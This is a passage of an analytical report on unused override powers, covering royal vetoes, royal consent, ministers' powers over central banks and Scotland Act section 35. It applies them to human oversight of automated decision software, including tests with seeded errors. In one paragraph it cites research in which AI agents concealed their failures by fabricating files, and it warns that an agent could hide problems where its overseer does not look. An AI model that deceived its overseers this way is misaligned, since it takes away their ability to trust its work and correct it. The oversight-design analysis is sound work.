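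A week earlier, the Queen's private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, had written to Kerr about such powers. He rejected the argument that long disuse ends them. He believed they made people think even when nobody used them, but that a holder should use them only at the very end, when there was demonstrably no other course. Kerr's critics and defenders largely disagree about whether that point had come.

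Baudouin and Henri were both Catholics who refused to sign a law that parliament wanted, but the results differed. Baudouin made clear that he did not mean to block the abortion law, and his ministers bypassed him by using a provision for a king who is unable to reign. Belgium had applied that provision only once before, when the Germans held Leopold III prisoner. The ministers approved the law on 3 April 1990, and parliament restored the king's powers two days later.

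Henri did not publicly explain whether he wanted to stop the euthanasia law or only to avoid signing it. According to Heuschling, most people believed he wanted to stop it. The government offered to let him sign and publish his moral objections, but he declined. Support for a republic rose to 36% in a poll taken just after the news broke, and 31% of respondents wanted him to abdicate. By the time he said in his Christmas speech that he had never claimed a veto, few people believed him. In March 2009 parliament amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed the grand duke's assent. Henri kept the throne until 2025, when he handed it over to his son.

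Henri might have kept his power if he had explained himself earlier, though two cases cannot establish this. Belgium also had a ready legal device for setting the king aside, and Henri refused during a financial crisis. But with an earlier explanation, the government would at least have known what problem it had to solve.

### The refusals we know about

Famous cases are a poor sample of how these powers work, since we remember them mainly because they caused a crisis. In British Columbia in 2017, Lieutenant Governor Judith Guichon, the Crown's representative in the province, refused Premier Christy Clark an election and asked John Horgan to form a government. Horgan governed for more than three years before the next election. Someone who knew only about Byng's refusal might think that refusing an election usually goes badly.

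Secrecy also hides some interventions. Queen Juliana of the Netherlands refused several times to approve government decrees, and in 1972 the government dropped a bill on membership of the royal house because she resisted it. When Hazell and colleagues wrote, there were still no official papers from which to judge what her successor, Queen Beatrix, had done in her reign, which ended in 2013. A historian comparing the two queens now would probably conclude that Juliana intervened more, but that may be partly because more papers from her reign have been released.

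Heuschling argues that vetoing a law is less risky for a monarch than people commonly assume, and he thinks this should worry supporters of democracy. Among European monarchies in which the monarch is supposed to stay out of politics, he finds only three refusals of assent since the First World War, in the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. None of these monarchs had to abdicate, and none of the countries became a republic.

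Three cases are a small sample, and a biased one, because monarchs choose when to refuse. Those who expected disaster presumably signed, as George V did in 1914 when ministers persuaded him not to withhold assent from Irish Home Rule. The three who refused may have had better reason than most to think they would survive. Other uses of royal power ended worse. Grand Duchess Marie-Adélaïde of Luxembourg had to abdicate in 1919, partly because of her political interventions, and Christian X of Denmark backed down in 1920 after he dismissed a government and crowds protested. Heuschling's cases show that a monarch can survive a veto, but we cannot use them to estimate the next monarch's chances.

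In 2026 Prince Alois of Liechtenstein blocked an abortion reform that parliament had approved, according to *Can an unelected Prince really overrule an elected parliament in 2026?* (Proctor, 2026). His veto is weak evidence about what happens when someone revives a dormant power, because it is in regular political use. Liechtenstein's prince is one of the few European monarchs who are supposed to have a major political role.

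### Consent to bills in Britain

Royal consent, which people often confuse with royal assent, provides better evidence of hidden influence. Parliament needs the King's consent (formerly the Queen's) before it can pass a bill that affects the Crown's powers or the monarch's property and personal interests. The Prince of Wales has a similar right over bills that affect the Duchy of Cornwall, the estate that provides his income. According to a UK Parliament account of the procedure, the responsible government department sends the draft bill to the royal household and its lawyers, normally at least 14 days before the department needs an answer.

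The palace has long described consent as a formality, and has said that the Queen refused it only on the government's advice. The House of Commons Political and Constitutional Reform Committee broadly accepted this in *Impact of Queen's consent on legislative process* (2014), which found no evidence that anyone had altered a bill as part of the process. The report explained that outright refusals were so rare because a request from ministers implies advice to grant consent, and ministers who do not want a bill to proceed can choose not to ask.

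Even the known refusals of royal consent are hard to count. In 1999 Tam Dalyell, a member of parliament, proposed a bill to give parliament the power to authorise military strikes against Iraq. *Royal Consent and Hidden Power* (Adams, 2013) treats the bill's failure as a refusal of consent, which Tony Blair's government used to prevent a debate. Paul Scott, replying to Adams, cites a news report in which Dalyell said that he would not go "crawling to the Queen" for permission. On that account, there was no refusal, because nobody had asked for consent. Either way, parliament did not debate the bill. The committee recommended that ministers should always seek consent for bills proposed by individual members, so that ministers could not use the procedure as their own veto.

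Documents that emerged later contradict the committee's finding about altered bills. Adams describes several in Verfassungsblog's *Consent to Govern* (2021). In 1973 the Queen's lawyers objected to a bill that would have revealed who owned shares in listed companies, because disclosing her holdings would have been embarrassing. Ministers created an exemption for heads of state, governments and certain other bodies, which covered her. Adams accepts that the palace's claim about refusals was literally true but considers it misleading, because a monarch who has already obtained the changes she wants has no reason to refuse.

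A similar procedure applies in Scotland. Carrell and Evans report in *Queen’s secret influence on Scottish law revealed* that civil servants wrote in a Scottish government memo that it was "almost certain" some bills had been changed before their introduction to address concerns about consent. Members of the Scottish parliament would never have seen the earlier versions. *The Guardian* had identified at least 67 Scottish bills that the Queen vetted. In 2021 her lawyers lobbied successfully for an exemption from a law on heating pipelines, which made her the only private landowner in Scotland with no duty to help their construction.

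The palace says it checks that bills apply to the Crown accurately and consistently, and that this does not change their nature. It also denied that the Queen had blocked legislation. The Week's *Queen ‘used royal consent rule’ to lobby for law change* reports that the investigations editor of the newspaper that made the accusation replied that it had accused her of lobbying ministers, not of blocking a law. Both statements can be true, because a royal household that gets bills changed in private does not need to block them.

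The documents are good evidence that the procedure affected legislation. They are weaker evidence of anticipated reactions in Friedrich's sense, because ministers may have made the changes out of courtesy or because the lawyers made a reasonable case. Hazell emphasises that ministers ultimately decide whether to make concessions. To show that the veto itself mattered, we would need evidence that ministers gave way because the palace might refuse consent. The closest evidence is a remark by Daniel Greenberg, who used to draft bills for the government. He compared the Prince of Wales's power of consent to a nuclear button that everyone knows he is unlikely to press, but added that "like the nuclear deterrent, the fact that it is there influences negotiations."

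Letters may also not show the strongest form of this influence. An official who knows what the palace dislikes might exempt royal land in the first draft, leaving the royal lawyers nothing to request. The number of bills the palace vetted doesn't measure this influence either, because it includes many that nobody objected to. The best evidence would come from comparing early drafts with similar clauses that did not affect royal interests, but governments seldom publish those drafts.

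### Can a power lapse through disuse?

In law, desuetude is the loss of a rule or power through long disuse. A disputed example is the Canadian federal government's power, under the constitution of 1867, to disallow, or cancel, any provincial law within a year of receiving it. Federal governments have used this power 112 times, most recently in 1943, against an Alberta law that stopped enemy aliens and Hutterites (a Protestant group who live communally) from buying land.

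Canada's constitution still contains the power to disallow provincial laws. The Supreme Court held in 1938 that the power remained in force, and in 1981 it said the power was still legally available, though it had fallen into disuse. On this view, only a constitutional amendment could abolish it. A government that used it today might break a convention and suffer serious political damage, but the provincial law would be void.

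The constitutional scholar Richard Albert argues that a written constitutional power can lose its force without an amendment, but only if political leaders knowingly leave it unused for a long period and publicly reject it. Canadian disallowance arguably meets both conditions, since successive governments have strongly opposed some provincial laws but left them to the courts. If Albert is right, a court might refuse to recognise a new disallowance.

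In a reply to Adams, Nick Barber, another constitutional lawyer, argues that a law can remain part of the system after everyone has forgotten it, but a convention exists only while people accept it. Disuse could therefore destroy a convention that allows someone to act while leaving the legal power intact. Heuschling describes a similar dispute in Luxembourg, where the jurist Léon Metzler argued in 1949 that custom had abolished the grand duke's veto. It was highly contestable there whether custom could override a written constitution. When Grand Duke Henri refused to sign a bill in 2008, politicians and lawyers still disagreed about whether he had the right.

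Nobody can settle the Canadian dispute without using the power or amending the constitution. In 2018 Toronto's city council asked the federal government to disallow an Ontario law that would shrink the council, and the prime minister declined to intervene. His decision added another example of disuse but did not show whether he thought the power had lapsed or only that using it would be unwise.

Other remedies may explain the disuse better than the passage of time does. Canadian courts can strike down provincial laws, and since 1982 they have also been able to enforce a charter of rights. This makes disallowance less necessary and harder to justify, and probably removes most of its deterrent effect. A provincial government that feared disallowance in 1900 might have changed its bill, but one that expects Ottawa never to act has no reason to, even if the power still legally exists.

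### Should anyone keep a power of last resort?

Supporters of reserve powers want someone to be able to act when other safeguards fail. The usual example is a prime minister who loses a vote of confidence but will neither resign nor call an election. The monarch, whom Hazell and colleagues call the "ultimate constitutional longstop", could then dismiss the prime minister. In *If the Queen Has No Reserve Powers Left*, Hazell and Morris had found it hard to imagine British politics ever requiring this. After the conflict over Brexit in 2019, Hazell called that judgement complacent.

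Spain offers the closest example of a head of state acting as a last guardian of the constitution. On 23 February 1981 armed civil guards seized parliament and held the government and all 350 deputies hostage. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional military commanders, had senior officials form a provisional government and condemned the coup on television. The occupation ended after about 18 hours. The outcome depended on the commanders' obedience to the king, and a guardian with that much influence may also be able to make a coup succeed. The commander in Madrid later said that he would have attacked parliament if the king had ordered it.

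The recent refusals of assent do little to support the case for a guardian because, as Hazell and colleagues point out, none of them was an attempt to protect the constitution. Juliana, Baudouin and Henri acted on personal conviction or in matters concerning their own families. A monarch can therefore use a veto kept for emergencies to block a law they personally oppose, such as one on abortion.

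Robert Blackburn, a constitutional scholar, thinks "reserve powers" is the wrong description. In his view, royal assent certifies that a bill has gone through the proper procedure, and the monarch has no personal choice in giving it. He thinks the monarch would still have a duty to dismiss a prime minister who clearly breached constitutional convention. Rodney Brazier, another scholar, allows the monarch somewhat more freedom. He argues that a monarch might veto a bill that subverted democracy, but he admits that such a bill would be very hard to define and would prefer the monarch to object in another way.

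Blackburn's approach would rule out a refusal like Henri's, though someone would still have to judge whether a breach is manifest. Kerr also presented his decision as a duty that followed from the Senate's refusal of funds, but his critics thought he had chosen to act too soon.

Hazell and Morris question how much monarchies gain from these powers. They argue that the British monarchy has not necessarily lost standing as it lost power, and that politicians may accept it because it is powerless and neutral. Sweden removed its king's formal powers in 1974 and kept its monarchy. In the Netherlands, the lower house of parliament took over the monarch's part in forming governments in 2012. Some parties expected politicians to go back to the monarch for help, but the first coalition talks under the new system went smoothly. The next talks, in 2017, took longer than any before them, though Dutch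 coalition talks had often been slow when the monarch was involved.

These examples show that a monarchy can do well without power. They don't show whether a country needs a guardian of last resort, because forming a coalition is ordinary political business and neither Sweden nor the Netherlands has since faced anything like the Spanish coup.

Britain's parliament abolished the monarch's power to dissolve it in 2011. In 2019 Boris Johnson failed three times to get the two-thirds majority he then needed for an early election, and parliament restored the old power in 2022. The deadlock was mainly an argument for letting prime ministers call elections, and it is little evidence of whether a monarch should be able to refuse one.

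Also in 2019, the Queen agreed to Johnson's request to suspend parliament for five weeks. The Supreme Court later ruled the suspension unlawful and void. It did what supporters of reserve powers might have expected the monarch to do, and it gave public reasons. But by then parliament had been closed for two weeks. Courts can take over this role only where such a delay is tolerable, which it would not have been during the 1981 coup attempt in Spain.

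## What do ministers' unused powers over public bodies show?

Ministers in Canada, Australia and Britain can overrule their central banks on interest rates, but none appears to have done so. These powers resemble an override of an automated system more than a monarch's powers do, because a government delegates a long series of technical decisions to a central bank and normally does not interfere. The record suggests that ministers hold back when using a power would badly damage their public standing. It is weaker evidence that the wording of the law restrains them, since a British power with almost no conditions also went unused.

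Governments let central banks set interest rates partly because they do not trust themselves to do it. A cut before an election makes people better off quickly, while the inflation it causes comes later. But a government that gives up the decision completely has no quick remedy if the bank makes a serious mistake, and voters will probably blame ministers anyway.

### Canada after the Coyne affair

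In 1961 the Canadian government tried to remove the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, because it had no procedure for overruling him. Coyne favoured tight money while unemployment was high. Ministers had earlier told parliament that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility, so they could not easily take charge of it once they disliked the results. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, asked Coyne to resign about six months before his term ended, and Coyne refused. The government then introduced a bill declaring his office vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill without hearing him. A Senate committee heard him and rejected it, and he then resigned.

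His successor, Louis Rasminsky, wanted a public statement of who was responsible for what. The bank would normally set monetary policy, but a government that seriously disagreed could direct it and would then have to answer for the result. Parliament put this into law in 1967.

The *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the finance minister and the bank's governor to consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive, and the bank must comply. The directive must be specific and cover a stated period. The government must publish it immediately and lay it before parliament within 15 days or, if parliament is not sitting, soon after it returns. No minister appears to have issued one.

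The Act lets a minister issue a directive without an emergency or a vote in parliament. But the minister must state exactly what the bank is to do and for how long, so he cannot give a vague order and later blame the bank for how it carried the order out. A directive also lets a government reject a policy without attacking the governor's character or conduct, although many people would expect a governor who received one to resign.

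### Australia's section 11

Australia had a similar dispute in the early 1930s. The treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more during the Depression, but the chairman of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government the money. The government could not compel him, and it could not change the law because its opponents controlled the Senate. Since 1945, Australian law has let the government make the final decision when it disagrees with the central bank.

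Section 11 of the Australian Government's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (2025) sets out the current procedure for when the government and one of the bank's boards disagree about whether a policy is "directed to the greatest advantage of the people of Australia". The treasurer and the board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement, and the treasurer may recommend that the governor-general, acting on ministers' advice, set the policy by order. The treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy, and the board must then carry it out.

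Since 1959, section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act has required the Treasurer to lay three documents before each house of parliament within 15 sitting days: the order to the bank, the government's explanation and the bank board's statement (Australian Government, 1959). Fifteen sitting days can stretch over two months or more, so an order might take effect long before parliament learns the reasons for it. Section 11 sets no time limit on an order and does not require parliament to approve it. The main restraint on the government is that the bank's objections will eventually become public alongside its own case.

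### The argument over repeal

In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank recommended that parliament repeal section 11, mainly out of concern that a government might use the power, or threaten to use it, to influence interest rates. According to a passage of the review quoted by The Conversation, an elected government in control of monetary policy might push the economy beyond its capacity, which would raise inflation without any lasting effect on employment.

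The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* summarises further reasons the panel gave to a Senate committee. No government had used the power, and the panel said similar jurisdictions had no comparable power. One member, Gordon de Brouwer, also objected that section 11 gave the decision to ministers. He thought any override should come from parliament, which could always pass a law.

The international comparison was weak. Treasury officials listed Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union as places where ministers had no such power. But ministers in Canada and Britain have one, and people generally regard both countries' central banks as independent.

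Former treasurers Paul Keating and Peter Costello and former governors of the bank Ian Macfarlane and Bernie Fraser all wanted to keep section 11, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Australian Greens' Dissenting Report*. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* quotes evidence from Macfarlane and Costello. Macfarlane thought section 11 would be valuable once or twice a century, in a major dispute that the two sides could not otherwise resolve. Without it, a government in a crisis would probably rush through a new law. Costello added that the new law might lack the existing safeguards, such as the duty to put both sides' arguments before parliament.

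*RBA Reform Bill* (Grudnoff, 2024), a submission from the Australia Institute think tank, opposed repeal. Grudnoff told the committee that an elected government should prevail over an unelected board in a serious disagreement. His colleague Richard Denniss thought repeal might make the bank less independent, because ministers who could not overrule it openly might pressure board members in private.

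The review panel took the power's disuse as a sign that Australia did not need section 11, while Macfarlane thought it showed that the procedure was demanding enough to deter all but the most serious uses. He also said that senior people at the bank were very conscious of section 11 and talked about it a lot. He had run the bank for ten years, so this is fairly good evidence that the power mattered, but it does not show how. Knowing about section 11 might have made the bank readier to please ministers, as the panel feared, or more confident that they would not interfere.

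According to an article carried by Desi Australia (2025), using the veto was considered on some occasions, and each time one side backed down or the two compromised. If this is right, the power probably affected policy. We would need letters or minutes from those disputes to know how often the bank gave way.

The panel's point about threats is the hardest for the defenders to answer. Section 11 makes an order public, but a treasurer could mention the power in a private meeting and nothing would reach parliament. The defenders could reply that the threat would not be very convincing, since the governor would know how much carrying it out would hurt the treasurer.

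Repeal would not have ended such threats either, because ministers could still have threatened to change the law. It would mainly have made the threat harder to carry out, because Australian governments seldom have a Senate majority and would usually have had to win over another party before overruling the bank. That is an advantage if the main danger is a reckless treasurer, but a drawback if it is another deadlock like that of the 1930s.

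The current governor, Michele Bullock, said she was "agnostic" about section 11 but was not sure how the bank and the government would resolve a disagreement without it.

### What parliament enacted in 2024

The government had accepted the review's recommendation and included repeal in a bill it introduced in November 2023. The Coalition, the main opposition group, withdrew its support in September 2024 because it feared the government would "sack and stack" the bank's board with its own appointees, according to InvestorDaily. The government then turned to the Greens, who wanted the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, to cut interest rates immediately. He refused, and they settled for keeping section 11 and another unused power over bank lending. Mckenzie (2024), in *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure*, reported the agreement on the last sitting day of the year, and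 the Senate passed the bill that day.

The new law therefore kept the override and applied it to the new Monetary Policy Board, which sets interest rates. It also requires the board to keep the government informed about its work. Board members are "not subject to direction from anyone", including the government, but this is subject to the Act's other provisions, so the override in section 11 still applies.

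The Greens' first demand gives some support to the review panel. Chalmers did not set interest rates, so he could have met the demand only by overruling the bank or persuading it to give way. A party whose votes he needed was asking for political control over an ordinary interest-rate decision. But he refused, as the defenders of section 11 would have predicted, even though his bill was at risk.

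### Britain's two powers

Britain has had such powers with very different conditions. A 1946 law let the Treasury give the Bank of England any direction it thought necessary in the public interest, after consulting the governor. The Treasury did not have to tell parliament or publish anything. Salib and Skinner (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks*, knew of no case in which the Treasury had used this power. George Osborne, then chancellor (Britain's finance minister), said in 2011 that his predecessors had never used it.

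When parliament made the bank independent on interest rates in 1998, it removed monetary policy from that general power and created a much narrower power to cover it. Under section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Treasury may direct the bank on monetary policy only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require this. It must consult the governor first and lay the order before parliament afterwards. The order lapses after 28 days, not counting long breaks in parliament's sittings, unless both houses approve it, and even then it can last only three months. While it is in force, the bank's usual duty to maintain price stability does not apply.

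The Act does not define "extreme economic circumstances". During the debates, a minister thought Britain's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would not have qualified, but that an event like the Gulf War might, because of its effect on oil supplies. A court would probably be slow to disagree with the Treasury, because the legal test is only whether the Treasury is satisfied. Parliament's vote is therefore likely the stronger check. Salib and Skinner reported that the Treasury had not used section 19 by 2020, and it does not appear to have done so since.

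The powers went unused in both periods, but for different reasons. Before 1998 the chancellor decided interest rates on the bank's advice, and the general power ensured that he would win any disagreement. After 1998 the bank decided rates and the chancellor normally did not intervene. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority moved from the chancellor to the bank, but a count of directions would miss this change because it would be zero for both periods.

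One chancellor, Alistair Darling, considered using the general power in the autumn of 2007 because he thought the bank was too slow to lend to banks that were short of cash. Officials told him that it might be legally possible to order the bank to act, but he decided against it because a public row with the governor, Mervyn King, would have been disastrous at that moment. Osborne later agreed that such an order would only have made the crisis look more chaotic.

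Darling's account gives a minister's own reason for not using a power. He did not expect to be able to keep the quarrel secret, and he feared the publicity, although the law did not require any. This points to a weakness in a power kept for emergencies, since an open dispute between a government and its central bank may do the most damage in a crisis. Parliament later created another power, with clearer triggers and procedures, for financial crises in which public money is at risk.

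### How a costly power can influence a bank

The economist Susanne Lohmann explained in 1992 why a government might want the use of such a power to harm it politically. In her model, which Salib and Skinner discuss, a government delegates policy to a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. The government keeps the right to overrule the banker, but doing so damages it politically.

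A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the harm the government sees in the bank's interest rate is the square of the gap between that rate and the one the government wants. If overruling the bank has a political cost of 4, the government will do it only when

gap² > 4,

or when they are more than two percentage points apart. If the bank wants a rate of 5% and the government wants 4%, the bank can safely ignore the government. After a severe shock, the government might want 2%. The bank then sets 4%, which is just close enough to avoid an override.

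The government never issues an order, but in the second case its power has moved the interest rate by a full percentage point. This is another example of an anticipated reaction. If the political cost were 9 instead of 4, the bank could have kept its rate at 5%. Conditions that raise this cost therefore make overrides less common and also let the bank depart further from what the government wants without risking one.

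The example assumes that each side knows what the other wants and what the downsides of an override would be. It also leaves out private pressure. The US Treasury has no legal power to overrule the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, on interest rates, but Salib and Skinner describe informal pressure from presidents including Johnson, Nixon and Trump. They suggest that a narrow, public power to overrule might protect a central bank better than having none. This is plausible, but comparing two countries cannot establish it, and a president with a formal power might have applied the same private pressure as well.

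### A power that a minister did use

Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998 lets a UK minister make an order stopping a bill passed by the Scottish Parliament from going for royal assent. The power had been unused for more than 23 years when Alister Jack, the Secretary of State for Scotland, invoked it in January 2023. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe either that the bill would breach international obligations or harm defence or national security, or that it changes the law on matters reserved to the UK Parliament and would damage how that law works. The minister normally has only four weeks to act. The order must identify the provisions the minister objects to and give reasons, and either house at Westminster can annul it.

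Jack blocked a bill that would have made it easier for people to change their legal gender, partly by removing the need for a medical diagnosis and lowering the minimum age from 18 to 16. He argued that two systems within the UK would cause practical problems and that the bill would affect equality law, which is largely a reserved matter. Scottish ministers challenged the order in court, arguing that he had blocked the bill simply because he disagreed with the policy. In December 2023 Lady Haldane, a judge of the Court of Session, ruled that the order was lawful. She considered whether Jack had reasonable grounds for his view, not whether she agreed with it. The Scottish government did not appeal.

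The case differs from the central-bank cases because the Scottish Parliament is an elected body that makes political choices. It still shows that stated grounds, published reasons and the prospect of a court case may not deter a minister. Jack probably risked less than a chancellor who overrules the Bank of England. Opinion polls suggested that many voters disliked parts of the bill, so publicity may even have helped his party. A chancellor also has to worry about financial markets. In 1988 Nigel Lawson, then chancellor, argued that if Britain made its central bank independent, a later government would hardly dare announce a reversal because doing so would damage market confidence.

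Section 35 also kept its full legal force despite going unused for 23 years. A Scottish minister who had assumed it would never be used would have been wrong, though nobody could have learned this from those years.

### Written directions to British officials

British ministers also have a power that they sometimes use, and each use leaves a record of who objected and who decided. A government department's most senior official is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to parliament for the department's spending. Under Treasury rules, the accounting officer must object if a proposal lacks legal authority, breaches standards of proper conduct, is poor value for money or is not feasible.

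The official first explains the problem to the minister, who may change the proposal or drop it. If the minister wants to go ahead, the official asks for a written direction. Once the minister gives it, the official must normally carry it out but is no longer personally responsible for the decision. The official sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, which examines government spending on parliament's behalf. Departments now normally publish directions too, unless there is a good reason for secrecy.

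A minister's direction can make a bad decision easier to challenge, even though it does not stop the decision. In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, the top official in Britain's aid department, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia because it was very poor value. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to pay. The National Audit Office later reported on the project, a campaign group went to court, and in 1994 the High Court ruled that the funding was unlawful. Lankester's objection left evidence that an expert official had warned against the project at the time.

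The number of directions is a poor measure of how often ministers and officials disagree. Ministers issued many of them in 2020 because officials could not show in the time available that emergency pandemic schemes were good value. Some of those officials may have thought the schemes sensible and only wanted the minister to take responsibility for the risk. The number also excludes cases where a minister dropped a proposal after hearing that it would need a direction.

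### Which conditions restrain ministers?

The table compares the main conditions on these powers.

| Power | Grounds | Publicity | Limit or later review | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, directive to the central bank | Disagreement about monetary policy | Immediate publication | Must cover a specified period | None known |
| Australia, section 11 | Disagreement about the public's advantage | Both sides' statements go to parliament | No vote or automatic end | None known |
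| Britain, general power of 1946 | Public interest | None required | None specified | None known |
| Britain, section 19 | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Order goes to parliament | Vote within 28 days, three-month maximum | None known |
| Scotland Act, section 35 | Listed harms, on reasonable grounds | Order gives reasons | Either house can annul, courts can review | Once |
| Direction to an accounting officer | Official's objection on set grounds | Normally published | Auditors and parliament can examine | Occasional |

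Limiting a power to narrow grounds may protect ministers from pressure to use it. Salib and Skinner found that members of parliament had repeatedly urged the Treasury to use its broad 1946 power, for example to make the bank publish governors' salaries. In 1953 one member wanted the Treasury to speed up the printing of banknotes with the Queen's portrait in time for her coronation. Members have pressed the Treasury far less to use its narrower powers. But those powers are much newer, and most of the requests to use the 1946 power concerned matters that the narrower ones would not cover, so the comparison only weakly supports limiting powers to narrow grounds.

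The evidence that publicity restrains ministers is better but still limited. Darling said that fear of a public row deterred him, and Macfarlane and Costello both thought the duty to publish explained why nobody had used section 11. All three had direct experience, although Macfarlane and Costello were also arguing to keep the law. Section 35 shows that publicity has little effect on a minister who expects the public to approve.

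The effect of personal responsibility is harder to isolate. The Australian government must formally accept responsibility for an order, but it must also publish the order, so we cannot tell which requirement matters more. Accounting officers' records could help if they showed how often ministers dropped a proposal after a warning, but departments seldom publish those discussions. There is even less evidence for later review. Nobody has tested the time limits in section 19, and the prospect of judicial review did not stop Jack, though it may have made him take more care over his reasons.

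All these conditions can also discourage a minister from acting when he should. The review panel and its critics mostly worried about a treasurer who interferes too much, but Darling may have held back when an order would have helped. A legislature designing a power to shut down an AI company's system would face the same trade-off, and so would the invented benefits agency. If the agency's director had to defend every suspension before parliament, she might leave faulty software running for another week.

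The agency could instead use written directions when deciding whether to keep the software on. An official who thought it was making too many mistakes would object in writing, and the director would have to fix the fault, suspend the software or order in writing that it continue. She could still make the wrong decision, but there would be a record that she had been warned.

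## How can an unused override stay credible and visible?

People respond to an unused override only if they believe that its holder would notice a fault and act on it. An agency can give them grounds for that belief by testing the override and publishing the results. Some tests take little time, while others would use up much of the time that automation saves.

### Who can respond to the threat?

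The comparison with heads of state fails for ordinary decision software. A monarch's unused power can influence a minister drafting a bill, because the minister can work out what the monarch might refuse. Ordinary decision software has no such expectations. If the director of the invented benefits agency secretly lost her power to stop its software, the software would decide the next day's claims in exactly the same way.

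The comparison still holds for the people around the software. If they expect the director to act, the developer may test updates more carefully, a manager may drop a plan to use the software on claims it cannot handle, and its operators may report problems sooner.

For example, suppose a thorough test of an update costs the developer €20,000, and skipping it raises the chance of a serious fault by 20 percentage points. A suspension would cost the developer €200,000 in lost fees. Testing then pays only if

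chance that the director would stop faulty software × 0.2 × €200,000 > €20,000,

which means that the chance must be above one half. If the director would hear about 60% of serious faults and act on 70% of those, the chance is only 42%, and the developer saves money by skipping the test. A developer who has never seen her stop anything has to guess both figures. If the contract pays the developer during a suspension, even a director who always acts gives it little reason to test.

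AI agents are a partial exception, because training can make their behaviour depend on how people react. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. It warns that an agent that can predict what its overseer will not inspect could hide problems from her.

The comparison also fails because the two powers have different practical requirements. A monarch can refuse assent by not signing, which needs no equipment, but stopping the benefits software requires a working control and people who can decide claims without the software. The Scotland Act's section 35 kept its legal force through 23 years of disuse, but a stop control could fail after a single update even though the director still had full legal authority to use it. The agency does have an advantage over a monarch in that it can rehearse using its power.

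### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risks only if she has the means to intervene, enough information to know when and how to do so, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adopts these four conditions but describes the third as agency, the ability to override a decision when appropriate.

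The director of the benefits agency needs more than a button on a screen to be able to intervene. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where people ignore whatever the overseer does. If the director's order halts new decisions but leaves last night's payments in a queue, she has only part of the power she thinks she has. An unattractive option, such as delaying hundreds of claims, is still real if she can carry it out.

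An official needs to see which records the software used and know which mistakes it tends to make. The director needs to know the error rates across many claims and what stopping the software would interrupt.

The two versions of the third condition lead to different checks, and the agency should make both. Sterz and colleagues are concerned with whether the official can pay attention and carry out what she decides, which exhaustion or unbearably dull work may prevent. The EDPS wording also draws attention to managers who forbid overrides, as some did in Poland's job centres.

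Overseers can have the wrong intentions without meaning harm. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the candidates who look strongest. An official with a daily target for completed claims has a similar conflict. An unclear role can also discourage overseers. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers. Many tried to check every test, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know what their job was and where the AI was likely to be weak.

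The conditions may also affect each other. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw less connection between their actions and the crash. Officials who regard their override as a formality might similarly stop trying to understand the software. But the experiment measured how knowledgeable people felt, which may differ from how much they knew.

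The four conditions are more useful for finding the cause of a failure than for predicting how well oversight will work. They are based on argument, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". An agency could meet all four and still have officials who miss most errors, so it also has to test the officials.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that an organisation places among real cases to see whether the overseer catches it. Airports do this with threat image projection. The system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into some of the baggage X-rays that screeners inspect, records the screener's response and then tells them the threat was not real. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

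Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of the fake threats projected into their X-ray images. They then had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. Of those, 34% looked wrong, either because the object was badly placed or because the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. If screeners recognise some fakes by these signs, the 88% overstates how often they would find a real weapon.

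The benefits agency could avoid some of this by reusing errors it had already found. It would change the claimants' details, put the claims back among current ones and withdraw them before any money moved. Seeding one claim per official per week would test each official about 50 times a year. An official who caught 40 of the 50 would have a measured catch rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. For the whole office, 400 catches out of 500 would narrow the range to between 76% and 83%. The agency could therefore measure the office's performance fairly well but should not rank individual officials by their scores.

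People miss more targets when targets are rare, so seeding may also make them more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment with 32 students, adding 50 seeded targets to 150 ordinary searches raised the hit rate in the ordinary searches from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. A larger experiment found no improvement for a letter that never appeared among the seeds. A further test suggested that seeding helps because people come to think targets are more common, not because they receive feedback.

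Seeds made from old errors may not help officials notice a new kind. A few seeds can measure officials' alertness but probably cannot increase it much. In the experiment, seeds doubled the share of searches that contained a target, from 20% to 40%, whereas one seed a week would raise the share of wrong claims an official sees from 0.1% to only about 0.6%. To raise it to 10%, the agency would need about five seeds per official per day, or 11,000 a year, and would have to make them all believable.

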